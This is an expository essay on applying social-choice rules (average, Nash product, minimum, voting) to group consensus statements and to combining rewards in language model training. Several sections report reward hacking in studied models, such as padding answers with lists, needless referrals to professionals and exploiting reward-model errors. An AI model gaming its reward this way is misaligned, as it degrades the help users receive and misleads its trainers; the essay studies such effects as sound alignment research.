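On a rating scale, the product can favor the same draft as either the average or the minimum. Suppose four people rate one draft 7, 7, 7 and 2, and all rate another draft 5. The first draft has the higher average, 5.75 against 5, and the second has the higher minimum. The first also has the higher product, 686 against 625. If the same scale ran from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the products would be 216 and 256, and the second draft would be chosen. The number assigned to "strongly disagree" seems like a minor detail of the questionnaire, but it sets the disagreement point here.

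### How people rated the results

The main version of the system chose the draft with the highest average predicted approval. Groups preferred its statements to those of prompted models without fine-tuning more than 70% of the time, and to the best human-written opinion more than 65% of the time. Bakker and colleagues also left some members' opinions out of the input without telling anyone. Those members were more likely to disagree with the resulting statement, so the drafts depended on what each person had written.

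Reranking accounted for a modest part of this success. In an experiment with 224 people, the main system beat a version with 1.4 billion parameters 59.4% of the time (95% confidence interval 53.7% to 64.7%). Bakker and colleagues describe its advantage over a single unranked draft from the same fine-tuned model as similar. The smaller version, trained on data partly produced by the larger model, still beat the large model about 75% of the time when the large model was only prompted. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from fine-tuning on well-rated drafts.

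### Average, product and minimum compared

Bakker and colleagues report their test of the welfare functions in an appendix. For each group, the same drafting model and reward model produced three statements, one chosen for the highest predicted average, one for the highest product and one for the highest minimum. Participants rated their agreement with each statement. The researchers then applied all three welfare functions to these ratings and counted how often one statement scored higher than another, leaving out ties.

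The choice of function did not work as intended, since no statement did best by its own measure. The three pairs of statements and three measures gave nine comparisons, and in eight of them the confidence interval included 50%. In the ninth, the statement chosen for its average had a higher minimum rating than the one chosen for its minimum.

That reversal may be due to chance. If there were no real differences, nine independent comparisons would produce at least one significant result 37% of the time, though the figure is probably lower here because the nine share data. The absence of the six predicted advantages is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that the three rules are equivalent. Choosing the best of 16 drafts by average had raised the win rate against an unranked draft from 50% to only about 59%. Two sensible ways of choosing from those drafts would presumably differ by less,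 which a small experiment could easily miss.

### Why the rule made so little difference

Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing by the average already raised agreement among the least satisfied members, so the three functions tended to select much the same statements. A simple calculation makes this plausible. If five people's scores vary independently from draft to draft and are normally distributed, the correlation between their average and minimum is about 0.67. If half the variation in each person's score comes from qualities everyone likes, such as clarity, the correlation rises to about 0.91.

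Small groups are part of the reason, but perhaps not the main part. With a hundred people instead of five, the correlation would fall to about 0.23 if their scores were independent, but would stay at about 0.92 if half of the variation were shared. Whether the drafts divide people matters more. The rules have little room to differ when everyone is on the same side of the question, as was the case in about half of the group discussions in the main evaluation and 63% of those on less familiar topics in a second evaluation.

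The drafts may also have been too similar in whom they appealed to. They weren't identical, since reranking helped, but some may have appealed more to everyone. The three rules give different results only when one draft gains one person's approval at the expense of another's. Fine-tuning on drafts with a high average quality rating would tend to remove the more partisan ones.

Bakker and colleagues drew the welfare function's parameter α at random when selecting drafts during data collection, so that the training data would cover the whole range. This prevented the data from favouring one rule, but it also meant that all three statements came from the same drafting model, and the welfare function could only select from that model's drafts. A model trained separately for each function might have learned to write different statements.

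Noisy predictions are another likely cause. They harm the minimum more than the average, because errors in five predictions partly cancel when averaged, while the minimum depends only on the lowest one. The reward model also learned only from pairs of drafts rated by the same person, a more specific problem because nothing in its training fixed one person's level of scores relative to another's.

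Suppose two people rate draft X 6 and 3, and draft Y 5 and 5. The reward model predicts the second person's ratings correctly but places both of the first person's ratings four points too low.

| Scores used | X | Y | Average chooses | Product chooses | Minimum chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real ratings | 6, 3 | 5, 5 | Y | Y | Y |
| Predictions | 2, 3 | 1, 5 | Y | X | X |

The average still chooses correctly because the error lowers both drafts' scores equally. The product and the minimum both switch to the wrong draft because the first person now looks like the dissatisfied one. Such an error would produce the reversal that Bakker and colleagues found, in which choosing by the average did better on the minimum than choosing by the minimum itself. This explanation is a conjecture, since a reward model shares its parameters across all the people it predicts and may learn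 sensible levels anyway. Asking people to rate all 16 drafts would have helped to separate the explanations. If all three rules had also chosen the same draft using the real ratings, the problem would lie in the pool of drafts rather than the predictions.

### Rankings in place of scores

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a later DeepMind system for group deliberation that replaced the welfare function with a simulated election. It again used fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla, one to write candidate statements and one to predict each person's preferences. It used the predictions only to rank the candidates for each person, then combined the rankings in the election. Participants criticised the winning statement, and the system wrote and ranked a new set of statements.

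Tessler and colleagues chose a voting rule under which near-copies of a statement do not split the vote. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, identifies the rule as the Schulze method and mentions resistance to strategic voting as a second reason for choosing it. The method compares every pair of statements by majority vote, and a statement that beats all the others wins. If the majorities form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares the strongest chains of victories between statements.

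Rankings avoid the problem of levels, because shifting all of one person's scores by the same amount leaves that person's ranking unchanged, but they discard strength of feeling. Suppose three people would give statement P 0.9 and statement Q 0.8, while two others would give P 0.1 and Q 0.7. The majority rule chooses P by three votes to two, whereas the average, the product and the minimum all choose Q. Losing strength of feeling is a considerable drawback for a group that wants a statement nobody strongly rejects, although the later round of criticism gives dissenters another chance to change the text.

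Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One member of each group acted as the mediator, with instructions and the promise of a bonus for writing statements that the others preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length. Outside raters thought the machine's statements captured the majority view better and found no difference in whether the two kinds of statement included the minority view. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one between 64% and 68% of the time. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the voting rule from that of the rest of the system.

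Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that such systems consider fairness only after a model has written the candidates. They represent each person by a language model, and that person's utility for a statement is the probability the model gives it. They then apply the Nash product to lotteries over statements, averaging each person's utility over the lottery and multiplying the averages. The lottery with the highest product guarantees that no subgroup can do better for its members by controlling only its proportional share of the probability, which would be 40% for two people out of five. In a small artificial test with 81 possible statements, lotteries chosen this way kept the guarantee however polarised the simulated people were.

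For a single statement, however, Blair and Larson use the max-min rule because they think everyone should find a consensus acceptable. Their search applies the rule as it writes the statement, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It produced statements with higher alignment for the worst-off person than the alternatives they tested, including the Habermas Machine. This is consistent with the idea that a fixed set of drafts had limited the 2022 experiment, though Blair and Larson used language models in place of people.

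### Approval from every side

The product can also be calculated from actual votes instead of predicted approval. Polis, an online platform for public consultation, sorts participants into groups with similar voting patterns and ranks their comments by the product of the groups' approval rates. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that even one small group can keep a comment from ranking highly if its members all oppose it. Each rate is (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2), which keeps it above zero. A group of three people who all vote against a comment therefore has a rate of 0.2. Even if three large groups supported that comment unanimously, its product would be about 0.2, lower than the roughly 0.32 for a comment with about 75% approval in all four groups.

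Equal approval rates do not always give the highest product. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) consider two groups that make up 70% and 30% of participants, and a comment that 60% of all participants approve. If the approval rate is 60% in both groups, the product is 0.36. If everyone in the smaller group approves but only three in seven of the larger group do, the product is about 0.43. Remesh, another consultation platform, uses the lowest group approval rate instead of the product, so it would score the even split higher.

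*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes "maximum equal approval", under which an answer to a controversial question should win approval from as many people as possible on each side, with the same percentage approving on both. Stray would ask people whether the answer fairly includes their perspective, and they can say yes without agreeing with its conclusion. A Nash product would tolerate more inequality. If one answer has 60% approval on both sides and another has 90% on one side and 59% on the other, maximum equal approval selects the first, but the second has the higher product (0.53 versus 0.36).

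Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested a formal version with 7,434 Americans and 20 political issues. They first excluded any response if another had higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. From the rest, they selected the response with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. A response with one paragraph for each side won on 60% of issues, and no other type won on more than 15%. Results were similar when they measured balance by the ratio of the two approval scores or by the lower score.

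This resembles the null result from 2022, but here real ratings replaced predictions and the responses differed by design, with some arguing for only one side. Averaged over all issues, the two-sided response scored 0.68 with conservatives and 0.69 with liberals on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude's default response, the next best, scored 0.64 and 0.70. The two-sided response ranks first by the sum, the product and the minimum of these averages. The rules can therefore agree because one available response is a good compromise, even without bad predictions or nearly identical drafts.

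## Adding log-sigmoid rewards as a product of acceptance probabilities

The approval rates that Polis multiplies come from counting votes. With the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model can estimate a similar rate for a response that nobody has voted on. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use such estimates to combine rewards for different properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They subtract a reference value from each reward, convert the result into the probability that the response is good on that property, and add the logarithms of the probabilities. This ranks responses by the product of the probabilities, which is a Nash product, although Wang and colleagues derived the formula differently.

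### From reward to probability to logarithm

Let rᵢ be the reward for property i and rᵢ(ref) the reward of a reference response to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues call a response good on property i if a judge would prefer it to the reference. Writing xᵢ for rᵢ − rᵢ(ref), the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of this as

pᵢ = σ(xᵢ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−xᵢ))

where σ is the sigmoid function. A reward model's arbitrary zero point disappears in the subtraction, even if it differs from prompt to prompt.

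The logarithm comes from the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues want a model that writes what the starting model would write, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, this model gives a response a probability proportional to π₀ × p, where π₀ is the starting model's probability of the response and p is the probability that the response is good. Raising p to the power 1/β controls how strongly the condition applies. The KL-penalised optimum for a reward u is proportional to π₀ × exp(u/β), which equals π₀ × p^(1/β) when u = log p.

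With several properties, p becomes the probability that the response is good on all of them. If the judgements are independent, this is the product of the separate probabilities, and the reward is

u = log(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K) = log σ(x₁) + log σ(x₂) + … + log σ(x_K)

This sum is the logarithm of an equally weighted Nash product in which each evaluator's utility is its acceptance probability pᵢ and the disagreement point is zero. The disagreement point corresponds to a response that no evaluator would ever prefer to the reference. Wang and colleagues do not mention Nash, so the connection to bargaining rests only on the algebra. They describe the sum as a logical AND and contrast it with the welfare functions that Bakker and colleagues used to settle disagreements between people.

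Suppose one response is very helpful but somewhat harmful, and another is moderately helpful and moderately harmless. The rewards below are relative to the reference, with helpfulness first.

| Response | Rewards | Sum of rewards | Acceptance probabilities | Product | Sum of logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lopsided | 6, −2 | 4 | 0.998, 0.119 | 0.119 | −2.13 |
| Balanced | 1, 1 | 2 | 0.731, 0.731 | 0.534 | −0.63 |

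If the starting model assigns both responses the same probability and β is 1, training on the sum of rewards makes the lopsided response 7.4 times as likely as the balanced one. Training on the sum of log-sigmoid rewards reverses the order, making the balanced response 4.5 times as likely.

Wang and colleagues give a closer case. One response has acceptance probabilities that are both 0.9, and another has 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw rewards have the same sum, so ordinary training would not favour either. The transformed rewards raise the first response's likelihood relative to the second's by a factor of about 1.8.

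### What the independence assumption does

Wang and colleagues assume that, for a given prompt and response, judgements about different properties are independent. The properties may still be related across responses, so helpful responses could be more harmful on average. The assumption rules out, for example, a mixture of strict judges who reject a particular response as both unhelpful and harmful and lenient judges who accept it as both helpful and harmless.

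An assumption like this is necessary because separate reward models don't show how the judgements overlap. Suppose half of all judges find a response helpful and half find it harmless. The share who find it both could be anything from 0% to 50%, and independence puts it at 25%. If 90% find another response helpful and 30% find it harmless, the product is 27%, so that response ranks higher. But if the judgements overlap as much as possible, the true shares are 50% and 30%, and the first response should rank higher.

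With complete overlap, the probability of being good on everything equals the smallest of the separate probabilities, so the max-min rule would be correct. With as little overlap as possible, the probability for two properties is p₁ + p₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative, and a plain sum of the probabilities would rank responses correctly whenever the result is positive. In this derivation, only independence justifies choosing the product over these two main alternatives. Without independence, the sum of logs is still the logarithm of a Nash product, but that product is no longer the probability that a response is good on every property. A developer would then need another reason to use it, such as a preference for balanced responses.

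### A limited penalty for very bad scores

The slope of log σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), which is always between 0 and 1. For the lopsided response, the slope is 0.002 at its helpfulness reward of 6 and 0.88 at its harmlessness reward of −2, so training puts strong pressure on making the response less harmful and almost none on making it more helpful. Even at a reward of −20, the slope is only about 1.

The marginal value of reward in the logarithm of the Nash product is 1 − p, where p is the acceptance probability. It equals the marginal value of probability, 1/p, multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid, p(1 − p). Although 1/p grows without limit as p approaches zero, the marginal value of reward does not, because one more point of reward raises a low probability very little.

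No finite reward produces a probability of zero, so no evaluator has an absolute veto and the method needs no floor. A low probability from one evaluator can still rule out a response when a better one is available. A product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor, so the balanced response, whose product is 0.534, beats any response with an acceptance probability below 0.534 on either property, however high the other probability is.

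This protection weakens when every available response is bad. For rewards far below the reference, log σ(x) is almost equal to x, so the sum of logs behaves like the ordinary sum of rewards. A response with a helpfulness reward of −3 and a harmlessness reward of −10 scores −13.05, which beats the −14.00 of a response with −7 on both. The first response's higher helpfulness makes up for its much worse harmlessness.

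### Training for helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model, using Anthropic's public comparisons of responses for helpfulness (44,000) and harmlessness (42,000). They used half of each set to fit a reward model with 220 million parameters and the other half for fine-tuning. They trained with PPO for 20,000 steps and repeated this with KL penalties of different strengths, which let them compare models that had moved equally far from the starting point.

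They first trained on one reward at a time. For harmlessness, the reference was a refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, a refusal would be too easy to beat, so the reference was the 85th percentile of the reward for each prompt, estimated from 64 responses sampled from the starting model. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every distance from the starting model, whether the judge was a larger reward model fitted to the same comparisons or a larger PaLM 2 model prompted to choose the better response.

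Wang and colleagues then combined the two rewards and compared the transformed sum with a weighted sum of raw rewards, using the best of the weights they tried between 0.1 and 0.9. A response counted as a win if the larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both properties. If the two scores were independent, only a quarter of the starting model's own responses would win. The paper plots the win rates but doesn't give numbers. The transformed sum had a higher win rate than the best weighted sum at all KL distances, and the gap became very large far from the starting model, where the baseline's win rate fell.

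The transformed sum also did better without any training, when Wang and colleagues used it to choose the best of up to 191 finished responses. The responses chosen with it tended to have similar scores on the two properties, while those chosen with the weighted sum often had one score much higher than the other. Choosing among finished responses stays close to the starting model, where little reward hacking occurs, so Wang and colleagues attribute these gains mainly to the logical AND.

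However, the experiments do not separate the effect of multiplication from that of the sigmoid, because Wang and colleagues compared the product only with sums of raw rewards. Averaging the acceptance probabilities would also score the balanced response above the lopsided one, 0.73 to 0.56, because the sigmoid reduces the value of an extreme helpfulness score. Training a model on that average would have shown how much the product adds.

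Their evidence on reward hacking is more direct. Models trained on the raw helpfulness reward wrote many more of their responses as lists, and those trained on the raw harmlessness reward often told users to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional. Both were much rarer with transformed rewards. At a similar KL distance, the transformed reward also produced fewer very low and very high scores.

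Combining raw rewards made the hacking worse. The model pushed its harmlessness scores very high even though harmlessness had the smaller weight, and then exploited errors in the helpfulness reward model to keep its helpfulness scores high too. The sigmoid removes most of the incentive for this, because once a response beats the reference 99% of the time, a higher score adds almost nothing to the transformed reward. When β is 1, raising that rate to 99.9% makes the response ten times as likely under the raw reward, but only 1% more likely under the transformed reward.

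### Results from other laboratories

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested the log-sigmoid on a single reward and got a less favourable result. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO and used the 85th percentile as the reference. The reward kept rising while the win rate fell, which the transformation should prevent. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions.

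| Reward used in training | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Raw reward | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th percentile as reference | 47.6% |
| Sigmoid without the logarithm, sampled responses as reference | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid prevented a collapse but left the model slightly worse than before training. One possible reason is the KL penalty, which at 0.005 was weaker than any that Wang and colleagues used. Another is that the log-sigmoid has a slope close to 1 for responses well below a high reference, so much of the training resembles training on the raw reward. The plain sigmoid did better, but it also had an easier reference, so we can't tell from this comparison whether dropping the logarithm helped.

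Fu and colleagues also compared the reward model's predicted preferences with a separate judge's verdicts. The two rose together until the predicted probability reached about 0.8, above which higher predictions were a poor guide to real quality. This matters for any method that treats acceptance probabilities as utilities. The log-sigmoid's slope has fallen to 0.2 at a probability of 0.8, so it gives the unreliable differences above that point little weight.

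The plain sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no value model that extreme rewards could destabilise. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the final win rate from about 52% to 62%, but on Qwen3-4B, the raw reward had a slightly higher final win rate, 84% against 81%.

Dropping the logarithm weakens the training signal when most responses are bad. *SHIFT* (2026), which presents a method for training video generators, found that sigmoid rewards within a group of samples became nearly equal when scores were very high or very low, and training stalled. Raw scores with clipped advantages worked. For rewards of −8 and −6, the plain sigmoid gives values only 0.002 apart, whereas the log-sigmoid keeps them about 2 points apart. The log-sigmoid flattens only at high scores, so it would avoid the problem for low scores but not for high ones.

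### A curve with an explicit threshold

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, take their curve from economics. The Inada conditions describe how much a person values a good such as bread. More bread is always better, but each extra piece adds less. The value of another piece approaches zero when bread is unlimited and grows without limit when there is almost none. For a reward r with threshold τ, their transformation is

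f(r) = b(r − τ) if r ≤ τ

f(r) = ((r − τ + 1)^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α) if r > τ, or log(r − τ + 1) when α = 1

The upper part is an isoelastic curve, and α sets how quickly extra reward loses value. The lower part is a straight line of slope b, so the function does not meet the last Inada condition. As with the log-sigmoid, raising a very bad score by one unit adds only a limited amount of utility.

If both rewards are above their thresholds and α is 1, adding the transformed rewards gives the logarithm of a Nash product whose disagreement point is one unit below each threshold. In their main experiment, however, Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed only the harmlessness reward and added the raw helpfulness reward. With their values of b = 2, α = 1 and τ = 0, the lopsided response from the earlier example still wins, with a score of 6 − 4 = 2 against 1 + log 2, or about 1.69, for the balanced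 one. Transforming both rewards would reverse the order, giving the lopsided response −2.05 and the balanced one 1.39.

They trained Gemma 2B on the same Anthropic data, using an equally weighted sum of raw rewards as the baseline, and had a larger Gemma model compare the responses. Excluding ties, the model trained on transformed rewards won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons. Ties made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons, so the model won about 34% of the full set and lost about 11%.

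The baseline showed obvious reward hacking. When asked about hot dog toppings, it suggested none, wished the user a great day and added that it was not a doctor. The model trained with the transformation suggested onions and garlic powder. However, it wrongly told another user that the actress Suzanne Somers played Cindy, rather than Chrissy, in *Three's Company*. Neither reward was designed to catch this kind of error.

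Two details weaken the main result. Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose their parameters from 24 combinations but did not tune the baseline's weights, which Wang and colleagues had done. Some of the 24 combinations also show how much the results vary for reasons other than the curve. When α = 0 and b = 1, the function is r − τ, which subtracts a constant from every reward and leaves the best possible model unchanged. Models trained this way with thresholds of −10, −1 and 5 should have matched the baseline, yet their harmlessness win rates were 66%, 47% and 67%. The chosen model's 75% is higher than all three, but the curve may account for only a small part of its advantage.

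### What the reference or threshold decides

In both methods, the reference or threshold separates rewards that still need to improve from rewards that are good enough. In the earlier example, moving the references by five points changes which response wins under the log-sigmoid.

| References | Lopsided | Balanced | Higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | −2.13 | −0.63 | Balanced |
| Both five points higher | −7.31 | −8.04 | Lopsided |
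| Both five points lower | −0.049 | −0.005 | Balanced |
| Helpfulness five points higher | −2.44 | −4.33 | Lopsided |
| Harmlessness five points lower | −0.05 | −0.32 | Lopsided |

When both references are very high, nearly every reward falls on the straight part of the curve, and the method reduces to summing the rewards. When both are very low, the balanced response still scores higher, but by only 0.04 instead of 1.5, which a KL penalty can easily outweigh. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend a reference that represents a good response the model can produce and that lies in the range where the reward model is reliable.

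Changing one property's reference shifts influence between the properties. Wang and colleagues see no clear meaning in weighting the logs, so they adjust the references instead. Because the best weighted sum for PPO training gave helpfulness a weight of 0.6, they raised the helpfulness reference from the starting model's median to its 75th percentile. Raising a reference differs from raising a weight in a weighted Nash product because the slope for each reward stays below 1 whatever the reference is.

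The two methods also differ in whether the boundary depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues estimate a separate helpfulness reference for each prompt, since a reward of 2 may be excellent for one question and poor for another. When they used zero for every prompt instead, the log-sigmoid did worse than the raw reward. Maura-Rivero and colleagues avoid estimating references by using one threshold for all prompts, which they choose by experiment. With b = 2 and α = 1, their choice of harmlessness threshold gave these win rates against the baseline.

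| Threshold | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | 64% | 56% |
| −1 | 50% | 66% |
| 0 | 75% | 52% |
| 5 | 60% | 9% |

A threshold of 5 probably put most responses on the steep part of the curve, where a point of harmlessness is worth two points of helpfulness. The model became much less helpful without becoming especially harmless. The other rows follow no clear order. A threshold of −10 should have made harmlessness matter least, but it produced a more harmless model than −1 did. A developer could not safely choose a threshold from a single training run at each value, given how much the results varied even when the threshold only subtracted a constant.

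## Nash welfare across groups of people

The log-sigmoid and threshold methods score each response on its own. When the evaluators represent groups of people, a developer can instead average each group's reward over all prompts and then multiply the averages. Economists call this product Nash welfare. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) work out how to maximise it when the groups' rewards are unknown and must be estimated from a fixed set of comparisons. They released the paper in March 2024 and have since revised it substantially.

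### One reward for each group

The paper's opening example has two groups of equal size and three possible responses. The first group gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the second gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group chooses A over B 62% of the time and the second does so 38% of the time, so the pooled data show an even split. The other two pairs also split evenly. A single reward model fitted to these data gives all three responses the same score, so which one the language model learns to write depends on chance. If it learns A or C, half the population gets a reward of 0.

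With a separate reward for each group, the Nash product is 0 for A and C and 0.25 for B, so B ranks first. The sum of the two rewards is 1 for every response, so summing ranks them equally. Separate rewards therefore help here only if the developer also replaces the sum.

The data must record which group each comparison came from. A group can be one person or many, but its preferences have to stay the same from prompt to prompt. Zhong and colleagues take the list of groups as given and weight all groups equally, so a group of 100 people has as much influence as a group of 900. Splitting one group into two identical ones doubles its influence relative to every other group, as Kalai's result on copies of the parties implies. The choice of groups therefore affects how much influence people have, and the method doesn't include a way to make that choice.

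Each group m has a reward of the form

R_m(s, a) = θ_m · φ(s, a) + C₀

where s is a prompt, a is a response and φ(s, a) is a list of d numbers describing the two, for example the last internal layer of a pretrained language model. The list θ_m contains the group's weights on those numbers, and the constant C₀ keeps all rewards positive.

Fitting d weights separately for each group would take many comparisons. Zhong and colleagues therefore assume that the groups differ in only a few ways. Every θ_m is a combination of the same r directions, with r much smaller than d. Comparisons from all groups help find these directions, so each group's own comparisons need to determine only r numbers.

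The estimates are still uncertain, so Zhong and colleagues build a confidence set for each group, containing all the weights that its comparisons leave plausible. The set is narrow for features on which the group has judged many contrasting pairs and wide for the rest. They then score each policy π, meaning each way of answering all the prompts, by its worst-case Nash welfare:

Ĵ(π) = minimum over plausible θ₁, …, θ_M of [V₁(π) × V₂(π) × … × V_M(π)]^(1/M)

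Here M is the number of groups and V_m(π) is group m's average reward over all prompts. The method selects the policy with the highest Ĵ. Because the averages are positive and each group has its own confidence set, the worst case combines each group's lowest plausible average.

Suppose one policy has an estimated average of 2.0 for each of two groups, but the second group has judged few responses of that kind. The lowest plausible averages are 1.9 and 1.2, with a product of 2.28. Another policy has estimates of 1.7, but better data put the lower limit at 1.6 for both groups. The product is 2.56, so the method chooses this policy. Using the lower limits gives some protection against reward hacking, since a policy gains nothing from high scores based on little data, but it does not protect against errors that the data consistently support.

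### How much welfare the method can lose

Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ C* × √[(r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n]

The symbols have these meanings:

- J is the true Nash welfare, π̂ is the selected policy and π* is the best one available, so the left side is the welfare lost.
- ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor".
- n is the number of comparisons from each group.
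- M, d and r are the numbers of groups, features and shared directions.
- δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails.
- C* measures how badly the comparisons cover the responses that the best policy would give. In full, it is the largest value over all groups of ‖Σ_m^(−1/2) x‖, where x is the average of φ under the best policy and Σ_m records how much the features varied between the responses that group m compared.

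Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. One group with unsuitable data can make C* large, which weakens the guarantee for every group. Inside the brackets, r² accounts for the error in fitting a group's r numbers, and d r² log d / M accounts for the error in finding the shared directions, spread over all the groups.

Sharing directions across groups helps only when there are many groups. With 4,096 features, three shared directions, 200 groups and δ = 0.05, the terms over n add up to about 1,550, compared with roughly 4,096 for fitting each group alone. With ten groups, they add up to more than 30,000. The omitted constants make this comparison rough, but a developer with three or four evaluators is unlikely to gain much from this part of the method. Zhong and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee losing less than about C* × √(r/n), so even with very many groups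 their bound may be too high by a factor of √r.

The same bound holds if J is the average or the minimum of the groups' rewards. It therefore gives no reason to prefer Nash welfare to the other two, but it shows that choosing Nash welfare need not require more data. A second theorem shows that no other available policy can raise one group's average by more than a small fraction without lowering another's, though this fraction grows in proportion to the number of groups.

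The experiments are small simulations without a language model. In the main one, 24 simulated groups in three clusters judged nine responses to each of three prompts, and the method searched all 729 ways of assigning one response to each prompt. It lost less Nash welfare than separate fitting or pooling at every sample size from 150 to 3,000 comparisons. Separate fitting improved with more data, but pooling still lost a substantial amount. The method's policies also did better than the pooled ones on both the average and the minimum. The comparison shows the value of keeping the groups apart, but Zhong and colleagues did not report how a policy chosen to maximize the sum of the same learned rewards would perform.

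### The constant that keeps rewards positive

C₀ cancels from every Bradley-Terry comparison, so no amount of comparison data can determine it. If θ_m has length at most B and φ has length at most L, their inner product lies between −BL and BL, so any C₀ above BL is large enough. Zhong and colleagues note that different values of C₀ can lead to different policies and that their guarantees hold for whichever value the developer has fixed.

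For example, suppose BL = 1 and the average rewards before adding C₀ are (0.9, −0.5) for policy P and (0.1, 0.1) for policy Q.

| C₀ | Product for P | Product for Q | Chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 2.4 × 1.0 = 2.40 | 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56 | Q |
| 3 | 3.9 × 2.5 = 9.75 | 3.1 × 3.1 = 9.61 | P |

Raising C₀ lowers the disagreement point and brings the product closer to a sum, as with the three responses ranked earlier. A researcher who is unsure how large the rewards can get will assume a large bound B to be safe, which forces C₀ up and weakens the protection for badly served groups. The problem does not arise in the example with A, B and C, where B's product exceeds the others by 0.25 for any C₀.

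The constant also limits scale invariance. Zhong and colleagues say an advantage of Nash welfare is that no group can dominate merely because its rewards have a larger scale. This is true if the whole reward is multiplied, including C₀. In their model, however, only θ_m differs between groups, and it is larger in magnitude for groups that choose more consistently, which gives those groups more influence. With C₀ = 3 again, a group that chooses one response over another 73% of the time might have rewards of 3.5 and 2.5, so the better response raises its factor by 40%. A group that chooses its favourite only 55% of the time might have rewards of 3.1 and 2.9, so its factor rises by 7%.

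An appendix mentions the usual bargaining form, which has a separate disagreement point for each group. Setting these points to the starting model's averages would remove the influence of both C₀ and the size of θ_m, but the theorems use C₀.

### Fair averages, unfair responses

A policy with high Nash welfare can consist entirely of responses that one group or another rejects. Suppose two groups' rewards are (1, 0) for response X, (0, 1) for response Y and (0.4, 0.4) for response Z, with the disagreement point at zero.

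| Policy | Average, group 1 | Average, group 2 | Product of averages | Average of products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always Z | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| X or Y, evenly mixed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Policy-level aggregation chooses the even mix, in which every response gives one group nothing, while response-level aggregation chooses Z. Adding a constant C₀ to all rewards does not change the policy-level choice, because (0.5 + C₀)² is always greater than (0.4 + C₀)². Applying the max-min rule to averages also chooses the mix, since the lowest average is 0.5 for the mix and 0.4 for Z. The order of averaging and combining matters more here than the choice between a product and a minimum.

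Zhong and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, which always give the same response to the same prompt. With a single prompt, this rules out the mix, so Z wins. With two equally common prompts and the same three options for each, a deterministic policy can answer one with X and the other with Y, and both groups again average 0.5. A model could therefore side with one group on questions about immigration and with the other on questions about taxes, and still have high Nash welfare. The restriction matters less as the number of prompts grows.

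If the groups care only about their averages, this is a good outcome, because each gets 0.5 instead of the 0.4 it would get from Z. Trades between prompts can also benefit everyone when the groups care about different subjects, just as Bill and Jack gained by exchanging objects they valued differently. The argument is much weaker when a single bad response does serious harm, because a cautious answer to somebody else doesn't compensate a patient who follows dangerous advice.

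Averaging first removes the objection based on Harsanyi's theorem, because a coin toss between X and Y now counts the same as a certain 0.5 for each group. But the toss then has a value of 0.25 although both of its possible results have a value of 0, which would be impossible if society's own choices followed expected utility. Anyone who thinks a fair chance has value in itself will accept this.

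### Retraining on data chosen by two rewards

A similar mixture can arise even if nobody calculates a product. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, study models that developers retrain repeatedly on the models' own outputs. In each round the model generates a pool of candidates. A random draw picks reward 1 with probability q or reward 2 with probability 1 − q, and the selection step then takes one candidate with a probability proportional to exp(reward). Repeating the draw and the selection builds the next training set. For a large pool, a round changes the probability p(x) of an output x to

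p(x) × [q exp(r₁(x)) / Z₁ + (1 − q) exp(r₂(x)) / Z₂]

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the current averages of exp(r₁) and exp(r₂).

With one reward, the model gradually collapses onto the highest-scoring outputs. Falahati and colleagues prove that with two rewards it can settle on a mixture of two regions, each containing the best outputs for one reward. They assume that the best outputs for one reward score poorly on the other and that the bracket stays below 1 for all outputs outside the two regions.

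When the regions are far enough apart, selection by reward 1 takes outputs only from region 1. Selection uses reward 1 with frequency q, so region 1 ends up with a share of q. If the separation is incomplete, the share can differ somewhat from q. For q = 0.3, the share ends up between 0.22 and 0.33 if each reward gives outputs in the wrong region at most a tenth of the selection weight it gives outputs in its own region.

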